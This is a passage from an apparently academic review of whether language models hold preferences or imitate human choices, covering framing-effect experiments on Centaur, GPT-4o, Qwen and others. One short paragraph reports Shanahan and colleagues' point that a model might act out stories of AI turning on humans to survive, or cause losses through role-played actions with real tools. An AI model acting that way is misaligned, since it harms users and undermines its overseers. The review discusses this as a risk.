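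For participants whose data was not used in training, Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, which corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a typical probability of 64%. The models that psychologists had developed for particular tasks, including one based on prospect theory, averaged 0.56, or 57%. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in some experiments that were not in its training data, such as a version of a familiar task that used magic carpets instead of spaceships.

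Centaur's results support the imitation objection because they show that training on prediction alone can produce a close match to human choices across many tasks. Few people would conclude that Centaur wants the points or money that participants were playing for. The original Llama, which didn't have the extra training, is almost as relevant. Its penalty was 0.58, nearly as good as the specialised models', so ordinary training had already given it much of the ability to predict people.

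Researchers dispute how well Centaur copies people when it acts alone. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole series of choices. For example, a person might choose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays out more often until the odds secretly reverse halfway through. A model that always predicts "same as last time" will be right on most turns, because people usually repeat themselves, but it will never switch machines when it plays alone.

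Centaur showed some of this weakness. Namazova and colleagues had it play 100 rounds with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds reversing after round 50. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the same machine throughout. The original Llama predicted individual choices less well but adapted more like the simple learning model used as the benchmark. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people did. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur's simulated rewards and exploration closely matched people's on another slot-machine task, the horizon task. On the same task, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce how people's choices change when they have more turns left. Both results can be right, because total reward can match even when the pattern of choices behind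 it differs.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) removed the instructions from four tasks, leaving only the record of what participants saw and did. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. It did so again when the instructions told it to output the letter J every time. Given only the sequence of key presses, it did better than them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns, though it did better with the original text. The letter J test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the record showed participants pressing other keys, and a good predictor of their choices should have ignored the instruction.

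Other critics question what a successful copy would explain. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behaviour does not imply explaining it, and that Centaur lacks basic human limits. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that it recalls too many digits and gives superhuman reaction times. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that people were never given the text-only versions that Centaur reads, so the comparison is between people doing a task and a model reading a description of it. More favourably, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur to simulate participants in 50 experiments, tested the resulting theories on ten human experiments, and concluded that such theories can generalise to people.

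These disputes affect how widely the imitation objection applies. The objection is strong for the disease problem because prediction works best when a vignette asks for one choice in response to a short, often famous text. It is weaker for long stretches of behaviour that a model generates itself, because copying becomes less reliable there.

### When the words stay and the meaning changes

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) ran the reverse of a framing test. They took 30 short moral scenarios and changed a few words, or even one letter, in ways that greatly changed the meaning. In one scenario, a man cut off an elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him". They asked 374 people and four models to rate the acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and each person saw only one version.

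The models' ratings were almost perfectly correlated with people's on the original scenarios (0.97 to 0.99), but much less strongly on the altered ones (0.46 to 0.64). When the meaning changed, people's average rating of a scenario moved by 2.20 points, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. For example, people approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini rated the two campaigns almost the same (3.86 and 3.81).

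This is the result to expect from a system that matches new text to similar text it has seen. Some of the altered scenarios, such as a man who stops his wife from "leaving earth or interacting with aliens", are odd enough to make the human average a doubtful standard. That objection is weaker for the prisoner example. All four models are now old, and none was a reasoning model, so we can infer little about current systems from the size of the failure.

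### Copying from the prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested copying directly by telling GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct how people had behaved, then asking them to choose for themselves. The first study described two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchanged one to one. In some sessions, the models read that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on, and in others they read the reverse. Each model then chose between a guaranteed amount in one of the currencies and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability.

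People's reported preference for one currency swayed 37.5% of sessions when the guaranteed amount was 10, which was worth the same as the lottery. It still swayed 17.0% when the guaranteed amount was only 5, even though favouring the popular currency then meant giving up half the money. Following the crowd here isn't clearly a mistake, because people might have an unstated reason to favour one currency.

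In the second study, Yechiam and Tarabeih tried to rule out that explanation. They told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Someone who valued the currencies equally would also choose the larger amounts, so these choices don't reveal a preference for Tenits. Both models still favoured the currency people had chosen, and GPT-4o inferred a human preference for it in every written answer. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this inference illogical. But their prompt also included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently" and introduced the choices with "Specifically". A reader who took the choices as examples of that statement would reach the same conclusion as GPT-4o. The researchers didn't test the prompt on people, so we don't know how many would do so.

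The paper is also inconsistent about whether the models distinguished the two cases. It reports an effect of d = 0.61 in the first study's results, but gives it as 0.82 when comparing it with the second study's 0.72. Choices that revealed nothing had slightly more influence than real preferences if 0.61 is correct, and slightly less if 0.82 is correct.

In the third study, on loss aversion, the models read about an invented experiment in which people accepted or rejected coin tosses that could win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. Different versions described the participants as loss averse or gain seeking, and gave their number as 10,583 or 43. In the fourth study, the models instead read the abstract of a real meta-analysis of loss aversion. The table gives the models' average λ after reading.

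| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 10,583 loss-averse people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 loss-averse people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 gain-seeking people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 43 gain-seeking people | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract reporting λ = 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting λ = 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The small sample had as much influence as the large one. A careful statistician would trust the small sample less, but people also neglect sample size, an error Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. In the third study, Qwen's figures are close to what pure copying would produce. Applying the paper's formula to the majority choices in the prompt, and counting an evenly split bet as accepted, gives a λ of 1.75 for the loss-averse group and 0.93 for the gain-seeking group. Qwen matched both almost exactly, while GPT-4o moved only part of the way towards the loss-averse group.

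In the fourth study, the difference between the models reversed. GPT-4o's λ rose from 1.09 with no abstract to 1.79 with the abstract reporting strong loss aversion, while Qwen's barely changed. When GPT-4o received the full text of the same paper, its λ was 1.52. Yechiam and Tarabeih see a risk that research documenting a human bias will become a self-fulfilling prophecy by causing models to adopt that bias.

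The design of the fourth study doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Its prompt told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below", and the information was a report that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. A model that follows instructions could reasonably treat this as a request to answer as those people would. The sessions without an abstract had no such instruction, so the rise from 1.09 to 1.79 combines the effects of the abstract and the instruction. The third study didn't include this instruction, so it is better evidence that a report of human behaviour can shift a model's choices.

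All four studies examine copying from a prompt, while the imitation objection concerns copying learned in training. A model might adopt whatever behaviour its prompt describes even if its usual biases have another source. Researchers need experiments that alter the training to find that source. GPT-4o's λ of 1.09 with no abstract in the prompt doesn't help much to identify it. That value looks low for a model that must have been trained on a great deal of text about loss aversion, but it is close to the lowest human estimate for similar bets.

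The falling rate of copying in the first study also suggests that the model was doing more than copying. In the logistic formula from the previous section, the reported human preference acts like the push from a frame, and the money at stake acts like the difference in value between the options. A follow-up experiment also suggests more than copying. When GPT-4o answered all the coin tosses together, the reported human behaviour affected its choices only where the gain and loss were equal. Someone who holds the imitation objection can reply that the model also learned from human text to favour larger sums.

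### Replies to the objection

People also learn preferences from others. Yechiam and Tarabeih call what their models did "social proof", a term from research on people who assume that something is good because others endorse it. A child whose family loves chess may come to love it by watching and joining in, and we wouldn't say the child is only copying. So a preference learned from others can still be a real preference. But this doesn't show that models have gone from copying preferences to having them, because the child goes on to play chess, enjoys it or doesn't, and can give it up, while pretraining corrects a model only for failing to predict what comes next.

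A related reply is that the origin of a disposition does not settle what it does now. Someone may have learned to save money by imitating their parents, but if they compare prices, postpone holidays and move their savings when interest rates change, the habit now guides their behaviour. Calling a model's behaviour mimicry can hide the question of what a copied disposition now does in the model. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), which argues that current systems mimic intelligence, warns that careless use of the word presupposes that they do nothing beyond imitation.

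*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) goes further, arguing that because we attribute minds to other people based on their behaviour, anyone who denied a mind to a perfect mimic would have to rely on something they cannot observe or apply a different standard. Schwitzgebel and Pober would say that a different standard is justified because we know why the mimic behaves as it does. The argument also concerns a hypothetical perfect mimic, whereas changing a few words was enough to distinguish the models that Schröder and colleagues tested from people.

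Whether a disposition is copied may not matter for questions of risk. Shanahan and colleagues make this point even though they deny that models have goals. If a model can send email or use a bank account, its role-played actions can have real consequences, such as a user losing money. They also note that stories about AI systems turning on humans to survive are common in the training text, so a model might act one out. A copied disposition could also be a goal in the sense used here, provided it held across varied circumstances. A tendency to pick the safe programme in a vignette has not yet met that condition, whatever its source.

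### Telling copying from preference

An observation can separate the two hypotheses only if they predict different results. Such a test is hard to design because a model that copies human behaviour well will also copy how people respond to outcomes. People usually prefer more money and more survivors, and their writing reflects this, so a model that shows the same preferences could be copying them.

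The altered disease problem from the previous section, in which the gamble saves far fewer people, is a useful first test. A model that only matched familiar wording would probably still give the familiar answer. Failing the test would be stronger evidence than passing it, because a model that had learned general patterns in human choices would also pass.

Researchers could also ask a model to predict what most people would choose and, in a separate session, to choose for itself. If the answers always agreed, copying would explain both. If the model correctly predicted that people would switch to the gamble under loss wording, but reliably made the same choice itself under both wordings, its own choice would be more than a forecast of human behaviour. The model might still have learned this consistency from examples of how a helpful assistant answers, so the test would show that it differs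 from people in general, but not why.

Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* describes an experiment in which a team gave hermit crabs electric shocks of varying voltage to find out when they would abandon their shells. Researchers then adapted the idea for language models, using a game that set points against descriptions of pain or pleasure. This avoids asking models about their inner states, since their answers may just repeat what people write. But models could also copy their choices from human writing, which is full of people weighing pain against reward.

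The best evidence would come from unfamiliar outcomes and from work the model does without being asked about its preferences. If a model learned during a task that an invented token led to some result, and then kept finding new ways to obtain or avoid that result, it would have little human text about the token to copy. Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition came closer to this than any vignette, and their seven models did no better work for outcomes they had ranked highly. Suppose 40% of models with preferences would show that result, since some might not believe the sponsor would deliver the promised outcome, and 80% of models that only copy would show it. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.5, and someone who was 30% confident that the models had preferences would drop to about 18%.

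## Preferences formed on the spot and wording that carries information

The parity argument and the imitation objection differ on what a biased answer shows, but both depend on the answer being biased. Calling it biased assumes that the chooser already had a preference, which the wording distorted, and that the wording gave the chooser no relevant information. Psychologists have challenged both assumptions.

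### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Here is an invented pair:

- The safe bet gives an 80% chance of $5.
- The long shot gives a 10% chance of $40.

Suppose a woman is offered a safe bet with an 80% chance of winning $5 and a long shot with a 10% chance of winning $40. Each is worth $4 on average. She picks the safe bet because she will probably win something. When asked to price each bet, she starts from the prize, because it is already in dollars, and adjusts 95% of the way towards the average value. She then prices the long shot at 40 − 0.95 × 36 = $5.80 and the safe bet at 5 − 0.95 × 1 = $4.05. This is called a preference reversal, because she puts a higher price on the bet she didn't choose.

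If she were willing to buy or sell at these prices, a trader could sell her the long shot for $5.80, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $4.05. She would be $1.75 poorer and hold no bet.

On the view that Slovic went on to develop, she may have no true preference between the bets. People often have no ready-made ranking, so they construct one when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent. Choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, and pricing draws attention to the prize. In the disease problem, the wording would similarly draw attention either to the people who live or to those who die.

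### Goals without a complete ranking

*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about rationality. Standard theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The slightest improvement to either option would break exact indifference, but a person who has no settled preference can stay undecided after such an improvement. For example, someone who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 might have no firm view on whether to take the hat or $14, and still have none if the offer rises to $15.

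The same can happen when options have several features. Suppose a person values one point of comfort at somewhere between two and three points of style, with no more exact rate. She should then prefer a chair scoring 5 on both to one scoring 4 for comfort and 6 for style. But if the second chair's style score rises to 7.5, her values don't determine which is better. If her choice then changes with how the chairs are described, neither choice is worse by her own standards.

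Gaps can also come from conflicting values. McKenzie and colleagues cite Sartre's student, who was torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. Both goals mattered greatly to him, but he had no principle for ranking them.

On this view, a goal can still exist without ranking every option. It rules out clearly worse options, but the wording, the method of asking or a passing mood can decide among the rest. To count as a goal in the sense used here, it only needs to be stable enough in what it rules out.

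The disease problem may fall within a gap in people's preferences. Even someone with complete preferences who cares only about the expected number of survivors would be indifferent between the programmes, and could switch with the wording without making a worse choice. This explains why switching might be harmless, but not why gain wording so regularly moves people towards the sure option. Researchers could also use incomplete preferences to excuse almost any inconsistency if they didn't check how wide the gaps were.

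When a language model is forced to choose between closely matched outcomes, the choice may create the preference it appears to measure. Averaging over both orders of the options, as Mazeika and colleagues did, gives a stable number whether or not the preference existed beforehand. Separate sessions may also make a model look less consistent than a person, because a model in a new session cannot carry forward its earlier choices. McKenzie and colleagues note that people may apply an arbitrary first choice to related problems, which protects them from harmful contradictions.

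### What a speaker's wording conveys

A measuring cup that holds four ounces and contains two is both half full and half empty. These descriptions are logically equivalent, since each is true whenever the other is. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the descriptions are also information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses.

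The descriptions "half full" and "half empty" fail this test. McKenzie and Nelson found in 2003 that speakers were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had previously been full. People who read that a speaker had called a cup "half empty" were also more likely to infer that it used to be full. The wording conveys a reference point, in this case the earlier water level.

Sher and McKenzie then tested this with real cups, without telling participants what the experiment was about. Each person was given a full cup and an empty cup, and was asked to pour half the water into the empty one and then place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. Although both cups now held the same amount, people asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full.

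A patient can learn something about a treatment from whether her doctor quotes the survival rate or the death rate, even though both figures describe the same results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of treatments that beat the usual one and for 50% of those that do worse, and otherwise quote the death rate. A patient who starts out 50% confident that a treatment is better than the usual one should become 62% confident if she hears the survival rate and 29% confident if she hears the death rate.

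Leong and colleagues (2017), whose experiments McKenzie and colleagues review, tested whether such inferences cause framing effects. People rated a basketball player as more valuable if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60% of shots". A second group estimated how well a typical player shoots, and gave lower estimates after reading the "made" version. A third group read both percentages and one of these estimates. They rated the player more highly if the estimate came from someone who had read the "made" version, so the inference alone was enough to produce the effect. Basketball experts, who presumably already knew how well a typical player shoots, showed a much smaller effect for the player but the usual effect for a medical treatment.

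This is good evidence for descriptions of a single object but, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, much weaker evidence for the disease problem. Both programmes in that problem are described in the same terms, so one would have to explain why a speaker's choice to talk about lives saved is a reason to prefer the certain programme over the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues know of no study that has established this.

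Pretraining should teach a model many of these regularities because they help it predict text. For example, writers who call a glass "half empty" may be more likely to go on to mention that someone has been drinking from it. A model that rates a treatment more highly when a doctor quotes its survival rate may therefore be making a reasonable inference from the doctor's choice of words. The same response would be a mistake if that choice carried no information. If a shop labels all its beef by the percentage of lean meat, the choice to state lean meat rather than fat reveals nothing about a particular pack, and it should not affect how a model rates that pack.

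### "At least 200"

Even the literal meaning of the disease problem may be ambiguous. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, points out that people often use a number as a minimum. Someone who says she has $20 for a taxi may have $25. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, the sure programme could save from 200 to 600 people, but if "400 people will die" means at least 400, it saves at most 200. It would then be sensible to choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

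Mandel gave participants a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region, then asked how they had interpreted the number in the sure option. 64% said they had read it as "at least" that many, 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". Only those who answered "at least" showed the framing effect. Since participants reported their interpretation after choosing, some may have picked one that justified their choice.

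He also tested sure options that gave both outcomes. In one version, 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, and in the other, 400 would die and 200 would not. The share of participants who read the number as a minimum fell to 24%, and the framing effect disappeared. Jou and colleagues also found no framing effect when they explained that only 200 vaccines were available. This explanation makes the two versions closer in meaning, because if at most 200 people can be saved, at least 400 must die.

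Adding the word "exactly" is a simpler test, and its results support Mandel less. In his own experiment, with about 38 people per version, 58% chose the sure option under gain wording and 26% under loss wording when the text was unchanged. With "exactly" added, the shares were 59% and 43%. The gap halved from 32 points to 16, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the procedure with about 98 people per version and still found a strong framing effect. They also report results from a yearly class exercise in which their colleague Uri Simonsohn uses "exactly". Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the sure option under gain wording and 25% under loss wording.

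"Exactly 200 people will be saved" makes the number precise but still mentions only survivors. The completed versions make the number precise and also mention the people who die, which weakens the frame itself. Either change could explain why the effect disappears in those versions. Another difficulty for the "at least" explanation, raised by McKenzie and colleagues, is that framing effects also occur with gambles for money, where few people would read a stated sum as a minimum. The "at least" reading probably accounts for part of the effect in some experiments, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

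### Caring about the description

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends framing effects in people who know that two descriptions apply to the same thing. In *Against extensionality* (2022), he uses the example of Agamemnon, whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people. He also prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, even though murdering her and following Artemis's will are the same act.

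Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. In an ordinary cycle, the person always prefers some other option to the one they pick. Agamemnon's preferences avoid this if the things he ranks are outcomes under a description. Bermúdez thinks quasi-cyclical preferences can be rational when a situation is too complex for any one description to capture everything that matters, and each description brings out a real reason for or against acting.

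Commentators questioned whether defining preferences over described outcomes solves the problem. *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022) objects that Agamemnon knows both descriptions pick out one outcome, so he can think about that outcome directly, and the restriction to described outcomes fails. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. On their account, one could say that Agamemnon values obedience and hates killing his child, an ordinary conflict between two features of one act. *Framing provides reasons* (2022) accepts that framing effects can be rational, but for a different reason, namely that a frame can work as implicit testimony. This is close to the account based on speakers' choices.

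The objection about aspects seems to us to describe the dilemma correctly, but it doesn't resolve Agamemnon's difficulty. If he has no way to weigh obedience against his daughter's life, his preferences are incomplete. Sher and McKenzie connect Bermúdez's cases to that idea in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*.

Bermúdez does not extend his defence to the classic experiments. He says people in those studies usually fail to notice that the options are equivalent, and typically back down when someone points it out. Kahneman and Tversky likewise wrote that people who gave conflicting answers still wished to be consistent. The evidence for this is mixed. Frisch (1993) asked people who had shown the effect on the disease problem whether the two versions called for the same treatment. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in another only 47% did.

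McKenzie and colleagues found something similar in unpublished experiments. With a slightly modified disease problem, 71% chose the sure option under gain wording and 55% under loss wording, and about 20% of participants changed their answer with the wording. After seeing the versions side by side, the participants who had changed their answer rated doing so as somewhat reasonable (1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3). Arguments for and against consistency barely changed the ratings. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question, and people may be reluctant to call their own answers unreasonable.

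A language model can also fail to recognize that two descriptions refer to the same situation, or can recognize this and still answer differently. Defending the second kind of shift on Bermúdez's grounds would require evidence that the model was responding to a real conflict of values, which rewording a simple vignette doesn't provide.

### Payne's test of words against symbols

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) examined how much a model's attitude to risk depends on the story around the numbers. He tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its extended thinking mode. Newer models have since replaced all of these. He wrote six scenarios, made a seventh by translating one into French, and ran each model 25 times on a gain version and a loss version of each. The model always chose among three options with the same average value: half a point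 for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points.

The table shows the share of decisions for the certain option, pooled across the five models. A positive framing gap means the models took more risk under loss wording, as prospect theory predicts.

| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% | 81 |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% | 42 |
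| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% | 30 |
| Border dispute in French | 40.0% | 24.8% | 15 |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% | −3 |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% | −6 |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% | −46 |

Payne concludes that the models absorbed human habits of judgement along with human language, and that different kinds of story activate different habits. In his abstract, he reports much larger effects in military scenarios than in civilian ones, but the sports scenario produced the largest effect. He also argues that the models cannot simply be repeating the textbook finding that people gamble when they are losing, since the career scenario shows the opposite. This counts against the crudest version of the imitation objection, but not against a version in which models learned how people talk about careers, sport and war.

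The main problem is that the gain and loss versions describe different situations. In the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left in the gain version, but the team is trailing by 15 points in the loss version. Protecting half a point is useless to a coach whose team is 15 points behind, and GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for choosing the all-out attack. In the career scenario, the loss version mentions widespread layoffs, which make a guaranteed job more attractive. The models may have responded sensibly to these facts, so the gaps are not clear violations of description invariance.

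The French translation is a better test of wording because it keeps the facts the same. In French, the framing gap fell from 42 points to 15, mainly because the models took the certain option less often in the gain version. It is hard to know how general this result is from one scenario and one translation.

Payne then removed the story and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same three options in mathematical notation, with a starting point below zero for losses and at zero for gains. When the models were free to declare indifference, o3 did so in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196 of 200. When they had to pick one option, both chose the certain half-point in every valid answer, whichever version they saw. Payne infers that the framing effects depend entirely on language.

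That conclusion is too strong, because the notation also specified what the models should value. It included the line V(Δ) = Δ, where Δ is the change from the starting point and V is its value, and an instruction to choose the action with the highest expected value. Under that rule, indifference was the correct answer, so the models had little chance to show a preference of their own. When forced to break the tie, they chose the certain option. This suggests a mild dislike of risk that the starting point doesn't affect, although they may have chosen that option because it was listed first.

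A fairer comparison would keep the facts and numbers fixed, change only the gain or loss wording, and leave the model to decide how much each outcome matters.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether a model reads "200" as a minimum by comparing the original disease problem with a version that says "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". They could also ask the model, in separate sessions, how many people might survive under each sure option. If the framing gap disappeared with "exactly", and the model had previously treated the numbers as minimums, the "at least" reading would explain the gap. If the gap remained, as it did for Simmons and Nelson's participants, something else must be responsible.

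Telling the model that a coin toss selected the wording would test whether it is drawing inferences about the speaker. In the doctor example, a patient who knows about the coin toss should stay at 50% confidence whichever figure she hears. A model that responds only to what the wording conveys should likewise stop shifting, but a plain bias should persist. Mentioning a coin toss might reveal to the model that it is in a framing experiment, so a control prompt should say that the coin decided something irrelevant, such as the patient's initials. Researchers could also supply the missing reference point, such as the usual survival rate, and check whether the effect shrinks as it did for basketball experts. Both tests suit descriptions of a single treatment better than the disease problem, where it is unclear what the wording implies.

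To test whether a model constructs its preferences on the spot, researchers could ask it to choose between two bets and, in other sessions, to price them, using unfamiliar amounts. They could then improve one option in small steps. If the model has a definite preference and the wording only biases its answers, it should choose that option slightly more often after each improvement. If its values don't settle which option is better, the first few improvements should make no difference, and it should start choosing that option more often only once the option is clearly better. A model that is only very weakly sensitive to outcomes would also show little change at first, so researchers would need to continue until one option is far better than the other.

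The clearest evidence of error would come from choices that leave the model worse off whatever happens. In Tversky and Kahneman's paired bets, the popular combination was $10 worse in every case than the combination of the two rejected options. McKenzie and colleagues accept that choosing it is an error, because neither a gap in a person's values nor a hint from the speaker can make $10 less the better result for someone who wants money. A model has probably read the original problem, so a test should use different amounts.

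## Gain and loss wording in models and people

The debate about biased language models starts from the claim that they respond to gain and loss wording as people do. People choose the sure option more often under gain wording than under loss wording, typically by 20 to 30 percentage points. Recent experiments let us compare the direction and size of this shift in models and people.

### Early tests on GPT-3

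The first tests used OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) gave it versions of the disease problem with different populations and probabilities. At the original probability of one-third, GPT-3 chose the gamble far more often when the options described people not being saved. At higher probabilities it chose the gamble under both wordings. Jones and Steinhardt suspected that people might do the same, since the gamble is then closer to a certainty, but they did not test people. Binz and Schulz (2023) also reported a framing effect in GPT-3 on classic vignettes. Both studies used problems close to published ones, so GPT-3 may have been drawing on text in its training data.

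### Six models, four risks

In late 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand reported a much larger test in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. They collected 11,519 choices from GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. All six models answered without a reasoning stage, at a temperature of 1.

Each scenario put something at risk: 600 people in an outbreak, a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 pieces of city equipment in a storm, or 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option kept one-third for certain, and the gamble kept either everything or nothing. The gamble's chance of success was one in three for the outbreak and the storm, and somewhere between 10% and 50% for the fund and the wildfire.

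The original texts worded the outbreak and fund scenarios as gains, and the storm and wildfire scenarios as losses. With those texts alone, a model that was more careful with people than with equipment would seem to show a framing effect. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore wrote a second version of each scenario with the same facts and the opposite wording, so that "200 people are saved for certain" became "400 people will die for certain". Their main comparison includes every topic in both wordings, with 120 runs per wording.

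They also varied how much a model could read before choosing. It either answered at once or could first open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, which covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. Each card had one line about each option, and the models nearly always opened as many as they could. The table shows the share of safe choices with no cards, followed by the framing gap in percentage points at each card limit.

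| Model | Safe, gain wording | Safe, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

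With no cards, all six models shifted in the same direction as people, by 27 to 79 points. Four of them mostly chose the safe option under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly chose the safe option under both. The choice of topics doesn't explain the result, because every model shifted by at least 23 points on the original scenarios alone and on the mirrored ones alone.

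### What the cards changed

GPT-4.1's framing gap fell from 62 points with no cards to 4 with four, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. It is hard to tell from these results whether more information makes a model less susceptible to framing, because most of the cards count against the gamble. In the outbreak, for example, the safe programme works immediately, while the gamble takes about two weeks, according to the timing card. At the three- and four-card limits, every model opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs.

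A push towards the safe option shrinks the percentage-point gap between gain and loss wording, even if wording affects the odds as much as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model chooses the safe option at odds of 32 to 1 under gain wording and 4 to 1 under loss wording, or 97% and 80% of the time. If the cards multiply both odds by five, they become 160 to 1 and 20 to 1, or 99% and 95%. The gap falls from 17 points to 4, although loss wording still divides the odds by eight.

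Something like this may have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its gap fell from 27 points to 7, but in Chandramouli and Gernand's regression, the odds of a safe choice under loss wording were about one-eighth of those under gain wording, both with no cards and with four. The four-card estimate is imprecise. GPT-4o-mini's gap grew even though the cards made it more cautious under both wordings. Between no cards and four, its share of safe choices rose from 83% to 100% under gain wording and by less, from 23% to 34%, under loss wording.

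The cards could also have narrowed the gap by stating both outcomes of the sure option. In the outbreak problem, the benefits card lists the 200 people who are saved, and the worst-case card lists the 400 who are not. In Mandel's experiments, people showed no framing effect when the sure option stated both outcomes.

The prompt format changed too. A model answered in one step without cards, but with cards it first named the ones it wanted and then chose in a second turn, which might by itself have affected the answer. The format was the same at two, three and four cards, and reading more cards within that range didn't reliably reduce the effect. Between two and four cards, the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

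Almost all of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak described in deaths. With cards, they chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of runs of that scenario, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. This text is the closest to the 1981 disease problem, so the models may have been reproducing a familiar pattern. It is also the only text in which the sure option is described as people dying. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test either explanation. A new scenario about deaths with a less familiar structure could help separate them.

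### The 198 students

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students at Pennsylvania State University, who chose how many of four cards to open and read. When they had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. The gap was 19 points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 30. It was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after all four, but these estimates are too imprecise to show whether a gap remained.

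These figures don't show that reading reduces framing in people, because careful students may both open more cards and pay less attention to wording. Every student saw the gain scenarios first and the loss scenarios last, and nobody saw the mirrored versions. The gap therefore mixes the effect of wording with the effects of topic, order and perhaps tiredness. Students opened all four cards in 54% of gain decisions but only 34% of the later loss decisions.

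Pooling all 792 decisions, however many cards the students opened, avoids one of these problems. Based on the counts that Chandramouli and Gernand report, students then made safe choices 67% of the time under gain wording and 56% under loss wording, a gap of 11 points. Pooling doesn't separate the effect of wording from those of topic and order, so the earlier experiments on people are still the better human benchmark.

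### Advice about a single risk

People are more likely to ask a chatbot whether to go ahead with a plan than to ask it to choose between programmes for 600 strangers. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 questions of the first kind about health, finance, education and careers, and legal disputes. In one, a person is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a good financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each question appeared with four different chances of success, from 20% to 80%.

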